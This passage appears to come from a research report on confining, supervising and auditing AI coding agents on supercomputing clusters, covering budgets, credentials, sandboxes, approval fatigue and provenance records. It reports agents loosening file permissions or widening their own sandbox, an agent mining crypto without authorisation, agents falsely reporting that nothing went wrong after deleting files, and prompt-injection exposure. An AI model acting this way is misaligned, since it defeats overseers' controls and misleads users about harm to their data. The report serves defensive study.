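Hayashi and colleagues report that the minimum also failed to keep the single agent working. The agent sometimes declared the project finished after about 30 minutes. When a hook then repeated the instruction to keep optimising, the agent gave the same answer and often just ran sleep commands. They attribute this partly to its failure to track whether it had reached the budget. But telling an agent that it has 80 points left to use doesn't give it new ideas if it has run out. A requirement to test a certain number of different methods would be closer to what the researchers wanted, although an agent could satisfy that carelessly too.

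Centres create a similar incentive for people when unused points expire. On Flow they expired on March 31, so a group with 30,000 points left in the middle of March had little to lose by letting an agent run. Whether this hurts anyone else depends on how busy the machine is. Iwase and colleagues report that Flow's GPU nodes were in use only about 18% of the time between April and July 2025. At that level of use, extra jobs would mainly have wasted electricity rather than other people's time. On a full machine, the same jobs would delay other people's jobs.

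### Agents that pay for every decision

*Credit-Budgeted ICPC-Style Coding* (Zhou, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested, outside supercomputing, how agents behave when each step costs credits. It entered agents in simulated programming contests with 12 problems each, worth 54 points in total. An agent started with 20 million credits and spent them on the text its model read and wrote, at a rate based on the model's commercial price. A hint cost 500 to 1,500 credits, and a test of the agent's code cost 10. The software showed the agent its spending at every turn and removed it from the contest when the credits ran out.

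The main results are averages over four contests, with five runs of each.

| Model | Score out of 54 | Credits used | Credits per point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.0 | 13.8 million | 1.0 million |
| GPT-5-Codex | 9.4 | 4.7 million | 0.5 million |
| GLM-4.5 | 2.3 | 7.2 million | 3.1 million |
| Qwen3-235B | 1.6 | 11.7 million | 7.3 million |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.4 | 1.3 million | 3.3 million |

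The number of credits an agent used was a poor predictor of its score. Qwen3-235B used 2.5 times as many credits as GPT-5-Codex and scored about a sixth as high. The strongest agents rarely bought hints, even when they were stuck and had more than enough credits.

Zhou and colleagues also ran one of the contests with half and with double the credits. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell from 13.2 to 8.3 with half the credits and was 13.0 with double. They conclude that the best models reach the limit of their ability before they use up their credits. GPT-5-Codex doesn't fit this explanation, because its score fell from 12.0 to 4.3 with both the smaller and the larger budget. A larger budget is unlikely to have hurt it that much. With only three runs per setting, chance may explain much of the difference, including some of Gemini's drop.

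The waste is easier to see in a separate trial, where Gemini 2.5 Pro worked on problems one at a time. It solved 41 of the 60 problems in the published results, using a median of about 0.57 million credits. It used slightly more than 10 million, apparently the limit, on each of the 19 it failed to solve. Those failures used 78% of all the credits.

A lower cap would have saved most of that. With a limit of 3 million credits per problem, and assuming it otherwise behaved the same way, the agent would still have solved 38 of the 41 problems and used 59% fewer credits in total. This calculation relies on hindsight, since nobody knew beforehand how many credits a typical solution would take. But a research group can learn this from its agent's first few tasks, then set a small cap for each new task and raise it only after looking at the results.

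Zhou and colleagues also gave teams of Codex agents different spending strategies. A team that ran as many agents as possible in parallel spent heavily on messages between its members and scored 3. A cautious team that worked in sequence scored 8 but took 300 minutes. A third team adjusted its work to the remaining budget and also scored 8, but much faster. This suggests that agents can make good use of accurate information about their remaining budget, though one score for each strategy is weak evidence.

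The scores themselves are weak evidence about agents on supercomputers. The models date from 2025, and current ones are far better at programming. The agents were also told that solving problems was much more important than saving credits. Model text accounted for almost all the credits used, and elapsed time didn't count against the budget in the main runs. The budget would have covered two million tests, whereas one careless production run on a supercomputer can use up a project's allocation. The agents also had no batch jobs waiting in a queue, so they never had to account for credits committed to queued jobs.

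The tendency to keep using compute on a hopeless task probably does carry over. In the Omokage tests, which set no budget, much newer models often kept working long after their code had stopped getting faster.

A hard cap can guarantee that a project loses no more than an amount it chose in advance, but only if the cap covers every job the agent can submit, counts compute committed to unfinished jobs, and doesn't replenish as past usage fades. Even then, it can't ensure that the jobs are useful, because the scheduler counts 1,000 points the same way whether the agent uses them to produce a faster program or to run a hung one for 40 GPU-hours.

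## Whether an agent can be kept away from systems and data outside its task

A compute budget doesn't protect files, because a job that uses a hundredth of a node-hour can delete a project's results or copy them to another computer. Which systems and data an agent can reach depends on the credential it logs in with and any sandbox it runs in.

### Four routes to the machine

An agent running on the cluster starts with its user's permissions. One running elsewhere needs a way to connect, usually an SSH key, a session the user has already opened, a tool server or the centre's web interface.

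An SSH key exposes the most, because it lets the agent open a shell and do whatever the user could do from a keyboard, in every project the user belongs to. Some centres issue keys that expire quickly, so a stolen key soon stops working. Users of Perlmutter typically renew theirs once a day, according to NERSC. But until the key expires, an agent that holds it still has all of the user's access.

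An open session exposes just as much, and the agent doesn't have to log in. The Nagoya agents sent their commands through an SSH connection that stayed open. Duke University's *Access via AI Agents* explains how to set this up and warns that a live connection accepts new commands without a credential. Anyone who can reach the connection on the user's computer can use it. Under Duke's settings, it stays open for 30 minutes after the last command, so once a person has passed a two-factor login, the agent may run several hundred commands without another check.

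Duke sends these commands to a compute node, in a job that by default has four processor cores, 16 GB of memory and an eight-hour limit. This keeps heavy work off the login node but doesn't limit which files the agent can reach. The only safeguard against the agent connecting directly to the login node is a line in its instruction file.

A tool server exposes whatever its developers put into it. Aalto Scientific Computing's server has a single tool, which searches the centre's documentation, so an agent can do little harm with it. Lentner presented a much broader server at Purdue, which covers file transfer, the scheduler, the filesystem and running commands. In the demonstration, an agent used it to write a job script, submit it, wait for an 11-minute job and analyse the output. A server like that exposes nearly as much as an SSH key.

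A web interface accepts requests for particular operations, such as listing a directory or submitting a job, so a centre can allow some and refuse others. Allowing job submission weakens this control, because a job can run any program the account may run. NERSC puts job submission in the same risk class as running an arbitrary command. An agent that can submit its own scripts through a web interface can therefore do most of what it could do in a shell, though it waits longer for results.

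### Whose computer the agent runs on

LUMI's terms of use forbid users to share their credentials. How this rule applies to agents depends on who controls the computer that the agent software runs on. Researchers may run an agent on LUMI itself or on their own workstation, even if the workstation holds their SSH keys. They may not give a password, key or other credential to an agent on a third party's system, such as an online chatbot that can use tools or a programming environment in a vendor's cloud.

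LUMI also forbids researchers from starting a tool server on the system and letting an online chatbot send commands to it, even if the chatbot never holds a credential. An agent on the researcher's own workstation is allowed to use the same server.

An agent run from a workstation differs from one run through a cloud service in who holds the means to log in. In both cases, the model chooses the commands and usually runs in a vendor's data centre. With a workstation, the key can stay on a machine the researcher controls, and the researcher can cut the agent off by disconnecting that machine. A cloud service that stores keys for many researchers could lose all of them in one break-in. LUMI's rule sensibly protects credentials, but it does little to confine an agent that has a permitted way in. Such an agent can still send the vendor any file it reads, which is presumably why LUMI separately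 tells users never to process sensitive or confidential data with agents.

LUMI depends on its users to follow the rule. NERSC can enforce a similar rule on its web interface, which accepts requests only from internet addresses the user has listed. A credential limited to the address of the researcher's own computer wouldn't work from a vendor's cloud.

### What an access token opens

Web interfaces normally require an access token with each request. The three compared below are FirecREST at CSCS, the Superfacility API at NERSC, and the Secure Scientific Service Mesh (S3M) at OLCF, the computing facility at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. The comparison is based on CSCS's *FirecREST*, NERSC's *Authentication* and OLCF's *Get a Token*.

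| | FirecREST | Superfacility API | S3M |
|---|---|---|---|
| How long a token lasts | 5 minutes | About 10 minutes | The user chooses |
| How to get another | A stored secret | A private key that expires after 2, 30 or 60 days | The user creates one on a website |
| What it permits | File operations, transfers and jobs, with all of the user's access rights | Depends on the security level; only the strictest allows jobs | The permissions the user selected, within one project |
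| Where it works from | No address limit described | Listed addresses only | No address limit described |
| Whose account runs the jobs | The user's | The user's or a shared project account | A project account |

The very short token lifetimes help if a token leaks into a log, because it will probably have expired before anyone finds it. They offer less protection against an agent, which usually also has access to the secret or private key and can request a new token whenever the old one expires. CSCS's own Python package does this automatically. A job that an agent submits in the last minute of a token's life can also run for hours afterwards.

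The lifetime of the secret or key therefore matters more, and NERSC limits it most carefully. Users register a "client", which has its own private key, and choose a security level for it. A client that can submit jobs or run any command expires after 48 hours and works from at most two ranges of IP addresses. A client that lasts 60 days works from many more addresses but can use only operations that would do little harm if somebody stole the key. NERSC extends the 48-hour limit to 30 days if the user's software passes a security review.

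Having to register a new client every two days could be awkward for a researcher with a long unattended run. The address limit also varies in strength. If a user restricts a client to Perlmutter's login nodes, anyone else on those nodes who obtains the key can still use it.

FirecREST's tokens are short-lived, but a token for a researcher who belongs to two projects gives access to both, so it would not contain Li's hijacked authorized agent. CSCS also has service accounts, which give automated programs access to one project's resources through credentials separate from any person's. CSCS's *Service Accounts* describes SSH certificates that last one minute, although a session that has already started stays open after the certificate expires. Using a service account with FirecREST is still experimental, and CSCS has to approve each account for it. With this setup, the program sends its long-lived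 key with every request instead of a short-lived token.

Oak Ridge's design comes closest to permission for a single task. The user chooses a token's project, permissions and expiry time. OLCF's *API Reference* lists separate permissions for computing and data streaming, so an agent that only moves data from an instrument need not be able to submit jobs. A token can also start working later or work only once, according to OLCF's *Tokens*. In principle, a researcher could give an agent one single-use token for each job it may submit. The centre's software, rather than the agent's, would then handle approval, but the agent would need another way to check the job's progress.

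*Secure API-Driven Research Automation to Accelerate Scientific Discovery* (Skluzacek, Prentice and colleagues, 2025) describes S3M, which checks each request for the user's identity, project membership and right to use the machine, along with the project's allocation and the centre's policies. S3M logs every request, rejects those that fail and passes the rest on, for example to Slurm. The paper lists AI agents among the intended users, but it describes work in progress and reports no tests of how well the checks work.

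If a hijacked agent had a token for project A, S3M could refuse its requests to project B because the token doesn't cover that project. The agent could still submit any job within project A's allocation, and perhaps change files that colleagues share there, because the token restricts it to the project and not to its task. A draft policy in OLCF's *Overview* states that the person who created the token remains responsible for it, even though the job runs under the project's account. OLCF also calls the interface an early release, suitable only for testing.

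Other centres issue tokens that give broader access. CSC in Finland says its personal tokens for FirecREST last 24 hours and give access to the same projects as a terminal login. It wants unattended systems to use a project's robot account instead. ALCF, at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago, issues tokens that last 48 hours, and its software can renew them for up to a week without a new login. These tokens can be used to submit jobs and, on some systems, to delete files.

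None of these tokens confines an agent that has another way into the system. If the agent runs on a laptop where it can also use the researcher's SSH key, it can log in with that key after being denied permission through the web interface.

### Sandboxes and containers

A sandbox can hide the user's SSH key from an agent and keep the agent out of files the user is allowed to open. CSCS recommends that users restrict the agent's permissions and also use at least one form of sandbox.

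The sandboxes that come with agent software have gaps. Claude Code's sandbox covers shell commands, but the program's own file tools and any tool servers run outside it. Codex's sandbox also covers commands and blocks their network access by default. OpenCode has only a permission system and no sandbox, and CSCS warns that an agent can still indirectly write outside its working directory.

Users can build a tighter boundary themselves. CSCS gives one example with bubblewrap, a small Linux sandboxing tool, and another with a container. NERSC suggests workspace-write mode, a simpler setting that many agents already have.

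| | What the agent can read | What it can change | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace-write mode | Everything the user can | The working directory | Depends on the agent |
| CSCS's bubblewrap example | Everything the user can, except SSH keys | The working directory and an output directory | Open |
| CSCS's container example | Only listed directories | An output directory and the agent's own records | Open |

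Workspace-write mode protects well against accidental deletion but does little for confidentiality, because the agent can still read every project its user can. The bubblewrap example has much the same weakness. It hides the SSH keys, but as Aalto Scientific Computing points out, a home directory may hold other secrets, such as API keys (the passwords that programs use for online services).

A container is safer for this purpose. In CSCS's example, the project directory is read-only, so the agent can read the code but has to save its work elsewhere. The researcher with the heat program would probably copy the source into the output directory, let the agent edit it there, and copy the changes back after checking them. A uenv, a software package that CSCS offers for a similar purpose, gives the agent extra programs but, unlike a container, does not isolate it.

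Network access is harder to cut off, since the agent has to reach its model. Anthropic's sandbox runtime can allow some addresses and block the rest, and CSCS offers a preview of it on one cluster. Another tool, nono, doesn't run on Alps because CSCS hasn't enabled Landlock, a part of the Linux kernel that limits what a program can access. CSCS is looking into enabling it.

Zheng and colleagues argue that checking the text of commands, as CARC does at USC, can't be enough by itself, because a script or another program can do what the check was meant to prevent. A limit in the kernel applies to the action, whatever led to it. But it can also block legitimate research, and Zheng and colleagues leave open how to avoid that.

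### Jobs that leave the sandbox

Restrictions on the environment an agent runs in may not apply to the jobs it submits. Leaving Slurm out of the agent's container avoids this problem, but the agent can then no longer submit jobs and debug them unattended.

CSCS lists two projects, husk and agent_sandbox, that aim to let an agent keep running jobs without submitting them directly. Both intercept each submission and make sure that the job, like the agent, runs in a sandbox. Husk currently works only with Claude Code, while agent_sandbox supports several agents. CSCS describes both as early-stage and asks users to evaluate them for their own work, so neither is ready to be the only safeguard for a group's data.

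Neither tool covers jobs that go through FirecREST, one of the routes CSCS recommends for keeping agents off its login nodes. A researcher who uses that route loses the tools' protection and would have to limit what the token's account can reach instead.

### What agents did at Harvard

Process records that Zheng and colleagues collected at Harvard show that agents often take risky actions, which makes these boundaries more important. The averages below include only users with at least one such action.

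| Action | Total by agents | Average per agent user | Total by people | Average per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forced deletion of files | 23,655 | 100.7 | 5,458 | 17.8 |
| Stopping a process | 5,612 | 40.1 | 24 | 3.0 |
| Discarding changes in version control | 1,726 | 8.3 | 141 | 4.5 |

Deletions and discarded changes are the findings closest to harm because they can destroy work, but the study doesn't report how many of them did. Most may have removed temporary files the agent had created a minute earlier, though the counts would be the same if one had removed the only copy of a colleague's results. Agents also issued commands at 20.8 times the human rate, so deletions may well be a smaller share of an agent's commands than of a person's, but the risk to files depends on the total number of deletions.

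Some of the deletions also appear to have been mistakes. When agents used a certain type of command to delete a whole directory, the directory's name was missing 3.5% of the time. Zheng and colleagues don't say what those commands removed, if anything.

The gap in stopped processes is probably exaggerated. Only eight people appear to have stopped a process, which is hard to believe on a cluster of that size. In an ordinary terminal, the usual command for stopping a process is built into the shell and doesn't start a process of its own, so a monitor that lists processes would tend to miss it.

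The other findings involve exposure, where something became easier to attack or misuse. Agents that ran into an error sometimes weakened a safeguard instead of fixing the cause, for example by loosening file permissions or widening their own sandbox. Zheng and colleagues give no counts for this. They also saw a server that opened the cluster to the public internet without a password. Over three weeks, 127 API keys were exposed.

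The study doesn't report that anyone used the keys or got in through the server, and it gives no comparable count of keys leaked by people, who leak them too. Still, the owner of an exposed key has to replace it even if nobody abuses it. OLCF's *Token Management* warns that on a shared machine, a secret can become visible to other users even when its owner has stored it carefully. The damage then depends on what the secret gives access to, which is a strong practical argument for tokens with narrow permissions.

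Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) describes one case in which an agent used computing resources for a purpose nobody had authorised. It happened during training, according to the article, which cites a paper by the Alibaba-affiliated team that built the agent. The machine was behind Alibaba Cloud's firewall and was not a public research cluster.

The most widespread exposure at Harvard is to material from outside the cluster. On the login nodes, 77.2% of agent users had agents that fetched such material, and 13.1% had agents that did so more than a hundred times. Most of it was software. While 58.1% of agent users had agents that downloaded code or packages, only 15.6% had agents that searched the web. Extensions such as plugins or tool servers, which 16.3% of agent users also ran, may bring in instructions written by strangers and run with the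 user's permissions.

Zheng and colleagues report no case in which fetched text redirected an agent, so these percentages measure opportunities for attack rather than actual attacks. People also download packages, but only agents risk prompt injection from the accompanying text, and installation instructions look much like instructions to the agent. A centre that blocked only web searches would leave package downloads, the main route for such text, open.

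LUMI and Aalto Scientific Computing both suggest installing the required software before starting the agent. The agent then has less reason to fetch anything, and the user can let it connect only to the model's server with less risk of breaking the task. This works for a program whose requirements are known, like the heat simulation, but less well when the agent has to find out which library is missing.

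## Whether people can review agents' actions in time and reconstruct them later

Somebody still has to notice when an agent does something wrong within the limits a centre sets. At Harvard, Zheng and colleagues found that agents issued a median of 3.53 commands a minute, compared with 0.17 for people, and kept working through nights and weekends. The median age of an agent's process was 7.5 days, though many processes probably sat idle for long stretches, waiting for a job or for a user to return. Even so, someone who works 40 hours a week is at work for less than a quarter of the hours when an agent could act.

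### The time it takes to read every command

At 3.53 commands a minute, an agent issues about 212 an hour. A person who needs ten seconds to read and decide on each command would spend about 35 minutes of every hour on review. Reviewing two such agents would take about 71 minutes per hour, so one person couldn't keep up.

The true number of approval prompts could be higher or lower. The Harvard monitor lists processes, so it may count a chain of three small programs as three commands, even though a person would approve the chain only once. It also misses the quickest commands.

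Ten seconds is about right to review a file listing but too short for a request with real consequences. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, timed 80 volunteers as they approved or denied requests from an agent that handled email, documents and purchasing. Each volunteer made 12 decisions using one of four kinds of prompt, and half the requests broke the user's rules. The last column below applies the measured times to an agent working at the Harvard rate.

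| What the prompt shows | Median time per decision | Unsafe requests approved | Review per hour of agent work |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 16.3 seconds | 55% | 58 minutes |
| The exact details of the action | 23.4 seconds | 43% | 83 minutes |
| Those details, the user's rules and a full log | 38.6 seconds | 33% | 136 minutes |
| The same facts, arranged around the consequence | 33.2 seconds | 24% | 117 minutes |

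Better evidence helped people catch more unsafe requests, but it roughly doubled the time they needed. The difference between the last two rows could be due to chance, since only 20 people used each prompt. Even with the best prompt, people approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests.

Review takes much less time if only job submissions and destructive actions need approval. At the median cycle of 16.3 minutes, an agent resubmits about 3.7 times an hour. The Harvard counts of forced deletions, stopped processes and discarded changes add up to six or seven a day for a user whose agents did all three at the average rate. Together, the resubmissions and destructive actions require about 36 decisions in an eight-hour day. At 38.6 seconds each, these take 23 minutes, while reviewing every command at that pace would take 18 hours.

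An agent that submits jobs in bursts would need more approvals than this. The software also has to recognise which actions are destructive. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but can run any code the script contains. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) simulated a policy that prompted the user only about payment amounts and new payees. Attacks succeeded in 31% of sessions, mostly through actions the policy allowed without a prompt. Reducing the number of prompts therefore helps only if the remaining ones cover the actions that can do harm.

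### Why people stop reading the prompts

NERSC describes approval fatigue as the point at which a user has approved so many routine actions that the prompt no longer works as a warning. Its answer is to let the agent act freely within the limits of a sandbox, with an approval policy that makes it ask before going beyond them. On a cluster, submitting a job should require approval, because the job will run outside the sandbox.

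According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), Anthropic reports that automatically approving sandboxed actions cut prompts in Claude Code by 84%. The same cut at Harvard's pace would leave about 34 prompts an hour, which would take about six minutes to review at ten seconds each.

Without such a cut, people approve nearly everything. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of individual actions and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts turned off. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents, which suggests that they pay more attention to a few large decisions, although they may reject a plan because they dislike the design rather than because they spotted a danger.

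A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless, since most commands are harmless. To test whether people catch dangerous commands, Anthropic paid 1,053 people to do coding work in a test environment and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An agent that issued commands at the Harvard rate and asked for approval each time would reach its 50th prompt in 14 minutes.

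Anthropic published these results to support a change to its own product, and the testers had no work of their own at risk. The volunteers in the study by Hossain and colleagues did much better, rejecting 45% of unsafe requests even with the plainest prompt. But judging requests was their whole task, and half the requests were unsafe. A researcher who is trying to get a simulation to run, and sees one dangerous command among hundreds of harmless ones, is in a situation more like that of Anthropic's testers.

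People describe their own habits more favorably. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) surveyed software practitioners, 107 of whom answered the questions about permissions. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skim them, and 21% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. In a much smaller study, *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 people used "Always Allow" just to get rid of prompts.

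Anthropic's remedy is auto mode, in which a second model approves or blocks actions. It blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the test with paid testers. In August 2026, Anthropic began making it the default on its individual and team plans. Unless the user or the centre changes the setting, a researcher who installs Claude Code on a cluster may now rarely see the prompts that Arizona's approval rule depends on.

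Auto mode has weaknesses that matter on a cluster. In an earlier test described in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, it let through 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude went beyond what its user wanted. In one incident from the company's records, a user wrote "cancel my job" and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, though it could have belonged to someone else. Auto mode is meant to block that action, but Anthropic says it doesn't replace careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure.

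### Watching a run instead of approving it

Experienced users tend to let agents act without approval more often, but also interrupt them more often. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions turned on full automatic approval in about 20% of them. By 750 sessions, the share had passed 40%. Over a similar range of experience, the share of turns (single stretches of work by the agent) that users interrupted rose from 5% to about 9%. Anthropic concludes that people shift from approving actions to watching and stepping in, and that requiring approval of every action would add friction without necessarily making anyone safer.

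That is a fair argument against requiring approval for every file listing, but weaker support for leaving an agent alone with a large allocation. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to supply missing technical information or a correction, so many interruptions were routine guidance. The data also don't show whether people stepped in soon enough to prevent harm. Most of this work was software development, where the user can often run the code and see the result within minutes, whereas a batch job may start at night and fail hours after anyone last checked it.

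In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 52% of respondents said they check the result once the agent has finished, and 40% said they let it run with little active monitoring. For these users, supervision depends on what they can find out afterwards.

### What the ordinary records leave out

Four kinds of record may survive an agent's session on a cluster.

| Record | What it contains | What it leaves out |
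|---|---|---|
| Scheduler accounting | Each job's number, name, project, resources, running time and exit code | Who or what wrote the script, and why |
| Shell history | Commands that a person typed at a terminal | File edits, and often the commands that agent software runs in its own shells |
| Agent transcript | The user's request, the model's replies, and the commands and their output | What a program did internally, and what happened after the session ended |
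| Log of checks, such as USC's | Proposed actions and the decision on each | The result, and anything that avoided the check |

An agent's own summary of its work is a poor substitute for any of these. Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files. Among the reports of actual or demonstrated harm that described the agent's reaction, the agent carried on as if nothing had happened in 68% and gave a false account in 11%. One agent erased a file and immediately reported that no problems had occurred.

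Records may not be safe if they are kept in the user's account. Git, the usual tool for tracking changes to code, keeps its history in an ordinary directory that an agent can overwrite or delete. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) asks organisations that run agents to protect their logs and make tampering detectable. A centre could do this by copying the records to a server that the user's account cannot write to.

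Even a complete set of logs may not show who acted. Suppose the researcher has two agents running in separate windows and is typing commands in a third, and one of the three submits a job that overwrites the results of the heat program. The scheduler records the same user name whichever one submitted it. Zheng and colleagues could tell agents from people only by tracing processes as they ran, and that evidence disappears unless someone saves it.

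*Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* (2026) explains that ordinary logs can record every action correctly and still not show which actions belonged to the same delegated task. The problem gets worse when agents give each other work. In an example from *Auditable Agents* (2026), one agent asks a second to act and the log identifies only the second, so an investigator who looked no further than that agent would blame the wrong instruction.

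If a centre runs agents under their users' own identities, as Thareja and colleagues do, it can find the responsible person but needs a separate session number to tell that person's actions from the agent's. The University of Arizona acknowledges that agent activity is hard to reconstruct and requires researchers to help with investigations.

### Which run produced the result

The same gaps can also make scientific results harder to trace. A conventional workflow system can record where a result came from because the researcher lists the steps in advance, but an agent chooses its steps as it goes, through the shell and the scheduler. Zheng and colleagues warn that a later reviewer may be unable to tell the run that produced a published result from the abandoned variants.

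Suppose an agent writes 37 versions of the heat program overnight and leaves 37 output files. The researcher puts the best result in a paper. Six months later, a colleague asks which version of the code produced it. The researcher can't tell from the job script, because it contains only the command `srun ./heat`, and the agent has recompiled that program many times since.

Reviewers can pick the wrong version of the code if they match it to a job by submission time. Slurm copies only the script when a job is submitted, so if the agent recompiles the program while the job is waiting in the queue, the job will run the new version. Reviewers could identify the right version if the job recorded a checksum, a short code computed from the program file's contents, when it started.

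Abandoned runs also affect how much a result means. If an agent makes 37 unrelated comparisons, and each has a 5% chance of showing an effect that isn't real, the chance of at least one false effect is:

1 − 0.95³⁷ = 85%

A paper that reports only the successful comparison hides this. Readers need to know how many attempts the agent made, including the failures.

Machine-learning researchers already use experiment trackers, which save the settings, code version and measurements of each run. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) points out that once an agent produces the runs, somebody has to check its report against the tracker. *AI-Driven Scientific Computing Workflows* (2026) adds that the record should explain why the work took a particular path, linking the model's decision to its inputs and consequences.

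Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues (2025) built *PROV-AGENT*, a system that makes many of these links. It connects each prompt to the model that received it, the response, the tool that used the response, the hardware that ran the tool and the output. They applied it to a metal 3D-printing project at Oak Ridge in which an agent chooses settings layer by layer. One bad choice can affect every later layer, and the linked records let a researcher trace a flaw back to the prompt and data behind it.

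The evaluation was preliminary, with no live connection yet between the printer's sensors and the simulation. The software also records only the tools that developers have marked in their code. A coding agent that can run any shell command would leave gaps in the record unless its shell tool recorded every command.

### A useful record of one job

In the earlier example, the heat program hit its time limit in job 469. If the agent then doubles the limit and submits job 470, a record would need to contain roughly the following for someone else to understand and check this step.

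| Part of the record | Contents for job 470 |
|---|---|
| Instruction | The researcher's request, in the original words |
| Who acted | The account holder, the agent session and any agent that delegated the work |
| Model and software | The versions of both, and the permission settings |
| Evidence used | The output of job 469, which stops at step 600, and the scheduler's record of the timeout |
| Decision | Double the time limit, with the alternatives the agent rejected |
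| Code and data | The code version, and checksums of the program and inputs when the job started |
| Request | The full script, for two nodes and 20 minutes, or at most 0.67 node-hours |
| Permission | The rule or person that allowed the job, the time, and what the prompt showed |
| Execution | The nodes, start and end times, exit code and node-hours used |
| Result | The output files and their checksums |
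| Later use | Whether the researcher kept or abandoned the result, and any publication that uses it |

Souza and colleagues' model covers much of this list. The entry on permission matters because a decision may involve several parties. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) recommends recording who proposed, approved, rejected or corrected each action, along with the evidence for it. The record should also include the agent's stated reason, but only as a claim, because a model can give a plausible explanation that did not influence its choice.

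Software could fill in nearly all of these entries automatically, but the last one depends on the researcher, who may not decide what to publish until months later.

A full transcript can also contain passwords and unpublished ideas. Thareja and colleagues collect usage data for each user but store the content of conversations only with consent. A centre that wants more assurance could keep a checksum of each transcript on its own server and leave the text with the researcher. Staff could then detect any later change to the text without reading it.

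Records may go unread even when they are kept. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 58% of respondents wanted lasting information or audit logs, but 42% said they sometimes skip or shorten their review of an agent's reasoning because of lack of time, fatigue or too much information. When a log grows by 212 commands an hour, a search function and a short list of unusual events would help reviewers more than extra detail.

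### What each kind of review can still prevent

Approval, monitoring and a later audit come at different moments, and some harms are complete within seconds.

| Harm | Approval beforehand | Monitoring during the run | Audit afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A job that is far too large | Can save all the node-hours | Can cancel the job and save the rest | Can only prevent a repeat |
| A program that hangs | Rarely visible in the request | Can stop it once someone notices | Can only prevent a repeat |
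| Deletion of the only copy of a file | Can prevent it if the prompt makes the effect clear | Usually too late | Can identify the loss, but needs a backup to repair it |
| A leaked password or key | Can prevent it if the reviewer spots the secret | Can limit further use | Can show which key to replace |
| An overloaded login node | Can stop obvious cases | Can end it quickly | Can find the cause |
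| A wrong scientific result | Rarely visible in the request | Sometimes visible in the output | Can correct it before publication |

The reports that Zhong and colleagues collected show that noticing harm quickly does little to save files. Where the information was available, 83% of users noticed the harm immediately, yet 40% of cases involved a permanent loss. Public complaints probably overrepresent serious accidents, so permanent losses are likely to make up a smaller share of all mistakes. But noticing a deletion within seconds may be no more useful than finding it in a log a week later.

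An agent can act without waiting for approval if its changes become permanent only when the user accepts them. Zhong and colleagues built a filesystem called YoloFS that holds an agent's changes in a temporary layer until then. If the agent deletes a directory, for example, the user can still reject the deletion later. In 8 of 11 tasks with hidden side effects, agents noticed and reversed the damage, and the other changes stayed in the temporary layer for the user to review. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often with YoloFS as without it and needed less of the user's attention.

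YoloFS runs inside the Linux kernel, so on most clusters a researcher would need the centre's staff to install it. It wouldn't cover jobs on other nodes unless those nodes used it too. It also can't restore used node-hours or undo the leak of a password, so a person still has to approve the largest jobs, and fixed rules have to keep the agent from accessing secrets.

An audit is most useful for scientific errors, because the harm often comes later, when other people rely on the result. If the researcher discovers before publication that an earlier job ran the wrong version of the heat program, they only have to repeat that job. Without a record of the program's checksum, they might have to repeat all 37 jobs.
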